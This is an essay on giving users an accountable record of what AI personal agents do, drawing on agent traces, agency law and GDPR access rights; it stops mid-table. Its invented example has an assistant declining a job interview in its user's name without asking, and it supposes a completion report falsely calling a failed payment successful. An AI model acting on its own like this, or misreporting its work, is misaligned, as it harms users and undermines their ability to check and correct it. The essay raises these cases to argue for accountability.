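# Giving users an accountable record of what their AI agent did

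## What an AI agent leaves behind when it acts for someone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal its user has set. It can send an email, fill in a web form, cancel a contract or pay a bill. Ordinary software, called the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls it outputs and returns the results. Companies that sell agents as personal assistants usually add a store of facts about the user, so that something the user said in January can still affect what the assistant does in August.

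An AI agent that acts for someone leaves a lot of data in several places, under the control of several companies. Most of it exists because some software needed it. A user who wants to know what the agent did has to start from this data.

Ana is an invented user who lives in the European Union and has had the same assistant for 240 days. On day 12 it renewed her home insurance. On day 60 it emailed her landlord about a leaking boiler. It booked her a trip to Porto on day 118 and cancelled it on day 131. On day 190 a recruiter wrote to offer her a job interview, and the assistant politely declined in her name. Ana never saw the recruiter's message. In month eight a friend at the company mentions the interview, and Ana asks her assistant what it has done for her since the beginning, and why.

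### One task, step by step

Ana asked her assistant to renew her insurance policy if the price hadn't gone up much. The harness combined her request with the assistant's standing instructions, some stored facts about her and a list of available tools, and passed it all to the model. The model produced some working notes and then a tool call (a single request to outside software) to open the insurer's website. The harness opened the site and added the text of the page to what the model already had. The model and harness repeated these steps through the login, the quote and the payment. Finally, the model wrote Ana a message saying it had renewed her policy for a year at €312.

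The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness has to supply the earlier steps as text at every turn. This is why a record of those steps exists, at least while the task runs.

| Step | Data it creates | Who normally holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's instruction | Her words, the time, any attached files | The provider; Ana's phone or laptop |
| Model output | Working notes, drafts, the choice of the next tool call | The provider |
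| Tool call | The web address, the form fields, the amount, the login | The provider; the website or app that receives the call |
| Result | Page text, screenshots, a confirmation number or an error | The provider; the website |
| Completion report | The closing message to Ana | The provider; Ana's phone or laptop |
| Effects outside the task | The new policy, the card charge, a confirmation email | The insurer; the bank; Ana's mailbox |

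The tool and the other party hold separate copies of the landlord's email. Ana's email service has the sent message, and the landlord has a copy that neither Ana nor the provider can reach. Messages may also pass through other companies. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers text their "dots", the personal agents it had launched a month earlier. A third-party messaging provider, Linq, sends and receives those texts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

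Ana's own devices may hold little record of what her assistant did. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. If Ana's assistant works the same way, the browser history on her laptop doesn't show the visit to the insurer's site.

### Five records that are easy to confuse

A log is a list of entries that software writes automatically as events happen. For the renewal, one entry might hold the time, the name of the payment tool, the amount and a success code. The harness writes this entry whether or not the model mentions the payment. ChatGPT users can already open one such log, the security history that OpenAI added in September 2026. It lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings, with the time, place and device, but not the tasks the agent carries out.

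A trace is the full ordered sequence of instructions, model output, tool calls and results from one task, and it is the most faithful record of what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also includes retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents. The trace of Ana's renewal could run to dozens of pages, most of them text from the insurer's website.

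A trace still doesn't establish why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced a step from what supports it, and point out that a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing. Suppose the trace from day 190 contains a stored line, "Ana is happy in her current job", which the assistant saved in her first month. Ana would then know that the line was in the model's input when it turned the recruiter down, but not whether the line changed the decision or was a good reason for it. To answer such questions, the survey's framework adds typed links between the items in a trace. The result is called execution provenance.

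That stored line belongs to the assistant's memory, the text or data it keeps about its user and reuses in later sessions. Memory is mostly about Ana. An entry recording that she likes aisle seats doesn't show which flights the assistant booked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had requested their own data under European law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to add something to memory or remove it; ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers detected requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but too few to explain the imbalance. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said. So a line like the one about Ana's job probably records something she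 once said but never asked the assistant to keep.

The same study shows how the records depend on each other. ChatGPT saves a memory by making a tool call, so Dash and colleagues searched the conversation files for those calls and found the user's message just before each one. They could trace an entry's origin because the conversation around it had survived. With the entry alone, Ana could read what the assistant had stored but would struggle to find out where it came from.

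At the end of a task, the agent sends the user a completion report describing what it did. A model writes this report, so unlike a log entry, it is a claim about the trace. If the payment had failed and the model had written that it succeeded, the report would contradict the log, and Ana would have read only the report.

A summary is a model's shorter account of past actions, written from a trace or from earlier summaries. When Ana asks her question in month eight, she gets a summary. She can't tell from the prose whether the harness has just fetched the logs or the model is working from a few lines of old notes.

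### Why the assistant can't simply reread everything

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes.

Suppose, as a plausible example, that the window holds a million tokens and Ana's assistant does three tasks a day, each taking 50,000 tokens, including web pages. Over 240 days, the assistant would do 720 tasks and use 36 million tokens, enough to fill the window 36 times. A larger window would help, but an assistant that did more each day would fill it sooner.

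The usual remedy is compaction. As the window nears its limit, the harness has a model summarize the older text and replaces the original with the summary. When the window fills again, the harness repeats the procedure, and the text to be summarized now includes the earlier summary. If Ana's assistant ran as one continuous session on the numbers above, the record of the insurance renewal on day 12 would have been rewritten more than thirty times by day 240, and each rewrite could have added errors.

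Instead of running as one endless session, a product can start each task with a fresh context window and load selected stored facts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a dot as starting with context from ChatGPT memory. This approach avoids the long chain of rewritings, but the window no longer holds the detail of earlier tasks unless the harness retrieves it. Some users run into this limit directly. The help index for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* lists an article on the notices "Context window full" and "Chat memory full", which can appear on the free plan.

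Compaction changes what the model works from, but it doesn't necessarily delete anything from the provider's servers, which may still hold the full trace of day 12. So when the assistant tells Ana it has no details about the renewal, the details may be gone, or they may be in a database that the assistant has no tool to search. The difference matters to Ana because in the second case she could still ask the provider for them.

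### What a current product shows its user

OpenAI's dots are close to Ana's assistant. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects and within limits the user defines. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Ana's example is slightly ahead of its time, because the oldest publicly available dot was 64 days old on that date.

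The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* resemble her errands. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or see that a television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Plus subscribers in the United States can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet.

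December's release also added an Activity view, which lists what the dot is doing and what it has done. According to Xcelcor, which relied on OpenAI's help pages and did not test the feature on an account, selecting a task opens each step the dot took. This is an action history, a record for the user of what the agent did on their behalf, and it contains much more than a completion report. Ana could have used it to find the message to the recruiter.

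But she would have had to open the view. Xcelcor advises doing so once a week, which seems about right, though it is the kind of chore people use an assistant to avoid. She might also have found the refusal but not its cause. According to OpenAI's help pages, users currently cannot view, delete or directly change individual dot memories, so the line about being happy in her job could stay hidden even if the screen showed every step of the task.

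Approvals also leave an incomplete record. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking, and it requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money. Ana's dot would presumably have asked her about the insurance and the trip to Porto. An email to a landlord or a recruiter falls into neither category, so whether the dot asks first may depend on the limits the user has set. For websites, the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many later visits.

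How long the material lasts depends on the feature. In ChatGPT agent, a separate mode that operates a virtual browser, chats, browsing history and screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI. Other features delete the raw material and keep a version derived from it. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) describes Computer History, which records the user's own clicks and typing on a Mac, keeps the raw event files on the machine for 48 hours, and turns them into plain-text memory files that ChatGPT can use. ChatGPT's Meetings plugin deletes the audio as soon as its notes are ready. Both designs have reasonable privacy justifications. But if an agent's action history followed the same pattern, Ana would have an account of her assistant's actions and nothing to check it against.

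### Four terms from European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on handling information about people, partly determines whether Ana can get more than the screen shows her. Four of its terms matter from here on.

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Ana's policy number and the stored line about her job are both personal data.

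A data subject is the living person whom personal data is about. Ana is a data subject, and so are her landlord and the recruiter, whose names and messages are in her assistant's traces.

A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and so must answer requests about that data. The provider is normally the controller for a consumer assistant, while the insurer is the controller of its own file on Ana's policy.

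A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and under the controller's instructions. A company that hosts another firm's customer database is a typical case.

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers more than information that identifies someone by itself. A liking for aisle seats identifies nobody, but when it is stored under Ana's account it relates to Ana, which is enough on the ordinary reading of the definition. Dash and colleagues found such data in 28% of the memory entries they studied, which seems low, perhaps because they had GPT-4o label the entries by their text.

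One company can be a controller for some data and a processor for other data. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for Europe excludes content it processes for business customers, such as firms that build products on its models. If Ana had bought her assistant from one of those firms, she would normally have to send her request to that firm, even though OpenAI's computers had produced all of the assistant's text.

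Regulators have started to examine how agents affect these roles. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), addresses controllers and processors who decide to use agents in their own handling of personal data. It does not cover agents used in the domestic sphere, though it notes that legal obligations may arise there too. Ana's assistant, which deals with her boiler and her holidays, therefore falls outside the guidance.

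## What makes a record accountable, and whether the user is owed one

Even if Ana found the email to the recruiter on an activity screen like OpenAI's, nobody would have to tell her why her assistant sent it, and she would have no obvious way to get the mistake corrected.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a professor of public administration, wanted a meaning narrow enough to check, and complained that people had come to use the word for almost anything good about an institution.

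Bovens wrote about ministers and European agencies, which answer to parliaments, courts and auditors. But a forum can also be a person who has delegated a task, as Ana has.

The obligation matters because without it the actor can choose when to explain itself. If the provider could remove the activity screen whenever it liked, Ana would have a useful feature but no right to an account. Scholars disagree more about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still get people compensation.

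For Ana, the consequences might be a refund, a correction sent to the recruiter, or a complaint to a regulator. A language model can't pay a refund or lose a customer. So although the model declined the interview, the actor that answers to Ana has to be a company or a person, most plausibly the provider.

### Why a log, a privacy notice or an apology falls short

Ana could use the log entry for day 190 as evidence, but she would still need someone to question. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) apply Bovens's definition to AI agents and also conclude that a log can be evidence in an accountability procedure but isn't the procedure itself.

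Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see which safeguards each one clearly described. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one a way for people to contest it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that they don't describe in public. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that developers have given much more attention to recording actions than to correcting them or letting people contest them.

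A privacy notice fails for a different reason. The provider writes it in advance, for everybody. Bovens doesn't count information given to the general public as accountability, which he treats as something that happens after the conduct in question. The notice might state that the provider processes Ana's messages to carry out her requests, but it can't include anything about what happened on day 190.

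An apology in chat isn't accountability, though it looks more like it because Ana can question the assistant and get an answer. Suppose she complains and it replies that it is sorry and should have asked her first. The model may no longer have the trace of day 190, so its explanation may be a guess. The conversation can take place without anyone at the provider knowing. The recruiter still has the refusal, and Ana has no more power to get it corrected than before.

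### What human agents owe

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Brokers and people who hold a power of attorney are typical examples. English judges were enforcing agents' duty to keep accounts by 1802, in a case that Judge Halliwell cited in *Papiss Demba Cissé v Sandra Diene & Anor* (High Court of Justice, 2025).

Other legal systems have similar duties. In the United States, the usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow but don't have to. For the English duty, lawyers consult the textbook *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, which Chief Justice Allsop quoted in the Federal Court of Australia case *QBE Insurance (Australia) Limited v Martin Insurance Agencies Pty Ltd* (2018). Germany and France put the duty in their civil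 codes.

| Rule | What the agent has to record | What the agent has to tell or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Restatement (Third), section 8.12 | Money and other property received or paid out for the principal | An account of that money and property |
| England: the duty in *Bowstead and Reynolds* | All dealings and transactions carried out as agent | Accounts at any time; on request, all books, correspondence and electronic documents about the principal's affairs |
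| Germany: Civil Code, section 666 | Enough to support the account; where money is involved, income and spending | Necessary news without being asked; the state of the matter on request; an account once the task is done |
| France: Civil Code, article 1993 | Enough to support an account of how the agent managed the principal's affairs | That account, and everything received under the principal's authority, even if it wasn't due to the principal |

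The American rule is the narrowest. It would cover the €312 that Ana's assistant paid the insurer and any refund on the Porto trip, but not the job interview the assistant declined, because no money or property changed hands. A separate American duty, in section 8.11, fits the interview better because it requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know. The German duty to give necessary news would probably cover the interview too, since anyone who handled Ana's correspondence ought to realize that she would want to hear about it. Under the English rule, she could ask for the email itself.

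Some American states have more detailed rules for people who hold a power of attorney. Florida's statute, as published by the Florida Senate, requires them to record all receipts, disbursements and transactions. The Texas Estates Code's *Section 751.104. Accounting* (2019) lets the principal demand an accounting that includes each action the agent took and each decision they made. A Texan who gave another human power of attorney would be entitled to something very like an action history.

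In the English case *Yasuda Fire & Marine Insurance Co of Europe Ltd v Orion Marine* (Colman, 1995), two companies had acted as Yasuda's agents, writing insurance on its behalf. Their contracts allowed Yasuda to inspect and copy the records but made the records the agents' property. After the relationship broke down, the agents refused access. Colman, the judge, held that Yasuda's right to inspect the records, including computer databases, had survived the end of the contracts.

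In 2013 the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to email. SCL's *Access to E-mails* (2013) reproduces much of the judgment, which concerned the company Fairstar and its former chief executive, Philip Adkins, who had kept business emails on his own computer. Lord Justice Mummery thought the lower court had been wrong to focus on whether Fairstar owned the contents of the emails. Fairstar was entitled to see them because Adkins had been its agent, regardless of who owned the contents or how he had stored them. The Law Gazette reported another case, in which the firm Horace Holman argued that its client had no right to see its internal ledgers. The court ordered the firm to provide copies of the ledgers where they recorded transactions it had carried out as agent.

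If these rules applied to Ana's provider, it couldn't refuse her request merely because the traces were in its own database or because she had cancelled her subscription. But it could hand over the traces only if it had kept them. In a 2016 case summarized in the New Law Journal's *Fiduciary duty* (2016), the Commercial Court treated record-keeping as a separate duty. It declared that two investment companies owed a dead client's estate duties to account for their transactions, keep proper records of them, and provide originals or copies on request.

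The Cissé case shows what can happen when an agent keeps no such records. Papiss Cissé, a footballer who played for Newcastle United, gave Madou Diene full access to his bank accounts. Diene made the online payments. Cissé didn't read the statements and trusted Diene to tell him if anything was wrong. When Cissé later asked for an explanation, Diene refused to give one. The bank statements listed the transactions, but Diene had kept no record of what they were for.

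The court ordered Diene to complete a spreadsheet giving the recipient and purpose of each transaction, and stating whether the payment was for Cissé's benefit and whether Cissé had consented. If Cissé had consented, Diene had to add when and how he had asked and when and how Cissé had agreed. Diene generally put "oral instruction" for consent and "no evidence" for proof. English law presumes everything against an agent who fails to keep proper accounts. How far that presumption goes depends on the context, but Halliwell saw little reason to apply it less strictly here, and gave Cissé judgment for £1,283,786.

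The court's columns work surprisingly well for recording what an AI assistant did. An accurate entry for day 190 would list the recruiter as the recipient and declining an interview as the purpose, and would leave the consent columns blank.

### From human agents to AI assistants

The argument for giving Ana the same right has three premises:

1. Whoever acts for another person owes that person an account.
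2. The assistant acts for the user.
3. The provider stands behind the assistant.

If all three are true, the provider owes the user an account.

Centuries of law support the first premise, but it is slightly too broad. In *Matter of Djeljaj*, a New York court cautioned that not every agency relationship creates a duty to account, although an agent who receives money or other things for a principal does have one. The parties can also agree to change the duty. An earlier American Law Institute version of the rule, quoted by Arkansas courts in 1957, begins "unless otherwise agreed". A safer premise is that whoever handles another person's money or property owes them an account of it, unless the two have agreed otherwise. That covers Ana's insurance and her trip. For the recruiter, she would need one of the broader European rules or the American duty to pass on information.

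The second premise is true in the everyday sense. Ana gives the assistant a goal, it deals with other people in her name, and those people treat the result as hers. The premise is false in the legal sense, at least under the American Law Institute's Restatement, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Software isn't a legal person, and the Restatement's official comments treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, calls the statutory term "electronic agent" oxymoronic for this reason.

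That term comes from American laws on electronic contracts, which Ana's side can cite in reply. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. An American user could therefore owe a year's premium on a policy she had never looked at. This exposes her to the same risk as the principal of a human agent, because choices she didn't make can commit her to a contract. She needs to know what those choices were to perform the contract or dispute it. However, the rule doesn't make the software a legal agent or give the user a right to any record. It also wouldn't govern Ana's own policy, since she lives in the EU, though her insurer will presumably still expect her to honour the policy.

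So agency law doesn't apply directly to an AI agent, because the agent lacks legal personality, but the analogy still holds. Human agents owe an account largely because they can change the principal's position and know things about it that the principal doesn't. Both are true of Ana's assistant. Human agents may also be tempted to profit at the principal's expense, and a provider that earned a commission on purchases would be similarly tempted.

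A provider would probably focus its defence on the third premise. It might argue that it sells a tool, and that a company selling spreadsheets doesn't owe its customers an account of their calculations. That comparison gets weaker as the software makes more of the decisions and the provider holds more of the evidence. Someone using a spreadsheet chooses each step and keeps the file, but Ana didn't choose to decline the interview, and the trace is on the provider's computers.

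A company that sells a tool can also have a duty to keep records. Cissé's banks supplied the online banking that Diene used. They didn't decide whom to pay, but Cissé could identify the payments from their statements. Legislators could require companies that sell AI assistants to keep similar records, without settling whether the company or the software is an agent.

Ana's lawyer might instead argue that the provider is her agent and the assistant is only the tool it uses. This avoids the problem of legal personality, but the provider must still have agreed to act for her and under her control. A company that advertises an assistant to buy things and make bookings for its customers has arguably agreed to this, though its terms of service may expressly deny it. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, the parties' label doesn't settle whether an agency relationship exists, so that denial wouldn't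 be conclusive. A term limiting the duty to account might be more effective, because the duty in section 8.12 is subject to the parties' agreement. In the EU, Ana could challenge such a term under the rules on unfair consumer contracts.

Under current law, Ana would have a reasonable argument but couldn't count on winning. The analogy supports creating a duty more strongly than it shows that one already exists.

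*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on agency law. Zhang argues that if people have a right to see data about themselves, they should also have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents did on their behalf. The proposal covers agents running on the user's own hardware, where no provider controls the log. Ana's assistant runs on the provider's computers, so she has less control over the record and arguably needs the right more. She already has the GDPR right of access, whether or not the provider is her agent, but that right covers personal data and may not get her an account of what the assistant did.

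### Five tests for a record

Whatever the source of the duty, the record has to let Ana question and judge what happened, so it must be complete, accurate, attributable, readable, and checkable by someone other than the agent.

Ana can't ask about an action she doesn't know happened, so the record has to be complete. The English duty covers all of an agent's dealings, and the Texas statute covers each action and decision. Listing every page an AI assistant loaded would be excessive, but the record should at least include every consequential action, meaning one that spends money, binds the user, discloses data, reaches another person or is hard to undo. The email to the recruiter reached another person, so it belongs in the record even though it cost nothing.

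Each entry also has to be accurate. A list that included the insurance payment but marked a failed payment as successful would be complete and still mislead her. Any reasons given for events must be accurate too. If the trace shows only that the line about Ana's job was in the model's input, the record shouldn't list that line as the cause of the refusal.

An attributable record links each action to whoever or whatever carried it out, and to the authority for it. Ana needs to be able to tell apart a payment she approved, a payment the assistant made under a general instruction, and something she did herself. The court wanted dates and methods of consent from Diene for much the same reason. He couldn't remember them years later, so the software should record who acted, and on what authority, when the action happens.

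Diene's case also shows why someone other than the agent has to be able to check the record. The bank statements were independent evidence of the payments, but the only evidence of Cissé's consent was Diene's word. Shi and DiFranzo see a similar risk when the AI system that acted also generates the explanation and the assurance that all went well. Ana could compare entries with her bank statement and mailbox, or ask someone she trusts to do it. Cryptographic methods can help show that nobody has altered the record since it was written, but they can't show that the entries were accurate in the first place.

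Finally, Ana has to be able to read the record. In *B. P. Medonza, Appellant, and B. K. Kiel, Respondent* (1957), reported by LawNet, the owner of a transport business in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had appointed a man to run it. The judges held that the man had to explain his account papers as well as submit them. Dozens of pages of trace for one insurance renewal would leave Ana in much the same position as that owner. A shorter version would be easier to read but might leave out the detail she needs to challenge a decision. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different readers different views, each connected to the same action identifier and source record. Ana could then start with one line about the recruiter and open the evidence behind it.

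## What users can obtain through the GDPR right of access

Ana can get some of this evidence without settling whether the provider is her agent. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask any controller whether it processes her personal data and, if it does, demand a copy of the data and certain facts about the processing. She doesn't have to give a reason. The controller normally has a month to reply, or up to three for complex or numerous requests, and it can't charge for the first copy.

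Suppose that on day 241 she asks the provider for all her personal data, including every record of what the assistant did on her account. The provider must first confirm that it processes data about her, which is a formality because she has an account. This confirmation would be more useful if she wrote to the recruiter's firm, which is responsible for its own files and may still have the email her assistant sent.

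The provider must then send the copy and state why it processes the data, who receives the data, how long it plans to keep the data and, in some cases, where the data came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, doesn't appear to have applied the right of access to an AI agent. Its closest decisions are about an exam script, a credit agency, a postal company and a bank.

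### How much of the trail is personal data

In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that opinions and assessments can be personal data as well as facts, as long as they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for his personal data. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The Court found that his answers were personal data because they reflected what he knew, the institute used them to judge him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were also his personal data, but the exam questions weren't.

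The refusal the assistant sent on day 190 is data about Ana by that test, even though she didn't write it, because it concerns her career and lost her an interview. The stored line "Ana is happy in her current job" also qualifies, whether or not it is true. The provider couldn't exclude the line for being model-generated, because the CJEU's *Pankki S* judgment (2023), about a bank's logs, confirms that personal data includes information produced by processing other personal data.

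The general terms that every visitor sees on the insurer's website are roughly equivalent to the exam questions, because they aren't about Ana. The quote for her flat, however, is about her.

The model's working notes are harder to classify. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see officials' internal minutes analysing their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but that the legal analysis in itself wasn't, partly because applicants couldn't check and correct an analysis as they could a fact. A provider could argue that the notes from day 190 resemble that analysis. Ana could answer with *Nowak*, which three years later treated an examiner's assessment as personal data. A note such as "user seems settled, decline politely" looks closer to the examiner's comment, whereas a note about getting past a broken web form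 is hardly about anyone.

Applied to the rest of the trail, these decisions suggest roughly the following.

| Part of the trail | Does the right to a copy reach it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with the assistant, and messages sent in Ana's name | Yes | Passages about other people |
| Memories | Yes | Whether overwritten versions still exist |
| Inferences about Ana, such as a guess at her income | Yes, even if they are wrong | Trade secrets in the method behind a score |
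| Tool calls | Yes, where they contain her details or record the use of her account | Purely technical entries, such as retry counts |
| Screenshots | Yes, where they show her details or her account | Whether she gets the whole image |
| Model reasoning | Probably, where the notes are about her | *YS and Others*, trade secrets, and whether the provider kept the notes |

A controller can withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but according to the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), it shouldn't use them as a reason to refuse all information.

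### Why a summary isn't a copy

In *FF v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court held that a person who requests a copy of their personal data must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all of it, and that a general description isn't enough. FF had asked CRIF, an Austrian company that sells credit information, for a copy of his data, including the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a list summarizing the data. FF had no automatic right to every document that mentioned him, but a controller must supply extracts, or even whole documents, where the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

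So the provider couldn't answer Ana's request by having its model write a two-page account of the past eight months. She might find the account helpful, but it wouldn't be a copy of her personal data.

The same decision should help Ana with tool calls. An entry might record only that the agent clicked element 14 at 10:32. Without the screenshot or the page text, she can't tell whether element 14 was "accept" or "decline". The CJEU repeated in *Pankki S* that context is essential where personal data come from other data or from empty fields. If the provider's log has a field for the user's approval, and that field is blank for the refusal, the blank is evidence that the assistant never asked her, which would be lost if the copy left out empty fields.

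A complete copy can still be close to useless if it is too long to read. On the numbers used earlier, Ana's tasks produced 36 million tokens of text. Article 12 of the GDPR requires the controller to communicate concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, suggests in its guidelines on access that controllers can reply in layers, giving an overview first and then the full data. Such a reply would resemble the linked views that Shi and DiFranzo propose. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the controller could just as easily sort Ana's data by database as by task in the overview.

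### Recipients, source and storage period

Another Austrian case began when a man asked the postal company Österreichische Post who had received his data. The company told him that it offered data to business customers for marketing and referred him to a website. During the litigation it added that the customers included advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. In January 2023 the Court held that he had a right to know the actual recipients. The controller may give only categories of recipients if it can't identify them, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

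A list of named recipients might be the most useful part of the provider's reply, because Ana would notice a firm she had never heard of. It should include the insurer, the landlord and the recruiter's firm, as well as outside companies that carry her messages or run tools for the assistant.

The provider might object that Ana disclosed the data herself, using its software, and that the people she wrote to are her recipients rather than its own. This is fairly convincing for an email she dictated, but much less so for one she didn't know about. Even if she wins that argument, Article 15 doesn't require the provider to list a date or a reason next to each name, so she would have to look for those in the copy.

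The rule on sources is narrower, because it applies only to data that the controller didn't collect from the person. If the assistant saved the line about Ana's job after reading a colleague's email, the provider would have to tell her whatever it knew about that source. But if the model derived the line from something Ana typed in her first month, the provider could answer only that the data came from her, although it is unsettled whether an inference counts as data collected from the person. To trace the line further, she would need the original conversation, which the right to a copy should cover if the provider still has it.

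The provider must also state how long it expects to store the data or, if it can't, how it will decide that period. The answer may differ for chats, screenshots and logs. Ana can use it to work out how soon she has to ask again, though it won't help her recover a screenshot from day 12 that the provider has already deleted.

On purposes, a provider is likely to offer broad phrases such as "providing the service" and "improving our models". For anything more specific, Ana's best argument comes from the bank case. (Article 15 also covers the logic behind certain automated decisions, which is a separate dispute.)

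### Is an agent reading Ana's files like a clerk opening a customer's?

J.M. was an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank, which the CJEU called Pankki S. In 2014 he learned that staff had looked at his customer data several times in the last two months of 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked at his data, when, and why.

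The bank refused to name the employees but explained why they had looked at his data. Someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer J.M. advised, and the internal auditors had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. A Finnish data protection official rejected J.M.'s complaint, reasoning that the logs were data about the employees rather than about him.

The CJEU held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. Opening a file counts as processing, and someone who knows when it happened can check whether it was lawful at the time. The court added that logs show how often and how intensively staff consulted the data, which helps the person check the controller's stated purpose. It did not give people an automatic right to the log itself, but said that providing a copy of its contents "may be necessary".

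Staff who follow the bank's instructions aren't "recipients" of the data, so J.M. could have their names only if they were essential for exercising his rights, and only after the employees' own rights had been considered. The Court thought his real doubt was about the bank's explanation. He could complain about that to the regulator, which can demand information from the bank.

The GDPR counts retrieving and consulting personal data as processing, "whether or not by automated means". Ana's assistant therefore processes her data when it searches her mailbox for a policy number, just as the clerk processed J.M.'s data by opening the file. She seems entitled to know when the assistant opened her files and for what purpose, although a provider could point to real differences between the two cases.

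The Court tied the right to the processing, whether or not the person knew about it, so it doesn't matter that Ana let the assistant in while J.M. learned about the consultations only afterwards. Permission can also be much broader than the user expects. Ana may have connected her mailbox so that the assistant could find a policy number, without imagining that it would read her doctor's letters. The dates and purposes would let her find out whether it had.

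The bank's staff opened J.M.'s file several times, but an assistant might open hundreds of documents in a day, and the harness passes the same text back to the model at every turn. Counting every pass as a consultation would produce a very long and mostly meaningless list. Counting each time the agent opened a file or ran a search would make more sense, but the judgment doesn't define what counts as one consultation.

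Software has no privacy to protect, so there is little reason to withhold an agent's name. If the provider runs several agents, Ana has a reasonable case for learning which one read her files, although *Pankki S* doesn't expressly give her that right and the provider might again cite trade secrets. If a human employee of the provider had opened her trace to investigate a fault, *Pankki S* would apply almost directly. She could learn when and why the employee opened it, but normally not the employee's name.

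The bank told J.M. why its staff had looked at his file in particular. A comparable entry for day 190 would be "to answer a message from a recruiter", and "to provide the service" would be far too vague. The bank could be specific because every member of staff involved had given the auditors a statement. An agent's provider can be that specific only if it recorded the task with each file access at the time. The judgment gives people a right to information that the controller has, and it's much less clear that a controller must reconstruct a purpose it never recorded.

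### When the provider can refuse

Under Article 12(5), a controller can refuse a request or charge a reasonable fee if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because it is repetitive. The controller has to prove this. A single request after eight months isn't repetitive.

It also matters little that Ana may want the data for a dispute about a lost interview. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted his dental records because he suspected bad treatment and was considering a claim. The Court held that the dentist had to provide the first copy free of charge, even though the patient's purpose was unrelated to data protection.

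The Court set a limit on the right of access this year in a case about an Austrian resident who had signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler. Thirteen days later he sent the company an access request. When it refused, he demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. The company then asked a court to rule that it owed him nothing, citing reports that he had done the same to many other businesses.

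In *Brillen Rottler* (19 March 2026), the CJEU held that even a first access request can be excessive. The controller must show, in the light of all the circumstances, that the person made the request with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating grounds for a payment, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A publicly known history of many requests followed by compensation claims can count as evidence of that intention.

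That is a lot to prove against someone like Ana, who used the service for 240 days and has a specific event to investigate. In the same judgment, the CJEU held that a person can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the right of access itself. The damage can include uncertainty about whether a controller has processed their data, provided that they actually suffered it and their own conduct wasn't the determining cause. A provider that ignored Ana's request would therefore risk having to compensate her.

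### What the Digital Omnibus could change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would make access requests easier to refuse. The member states negotiate their own version in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, shows its changes to the Commission's wording.

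| Text | When an access request is abusive | What the controller has to show |
|---|---|---|
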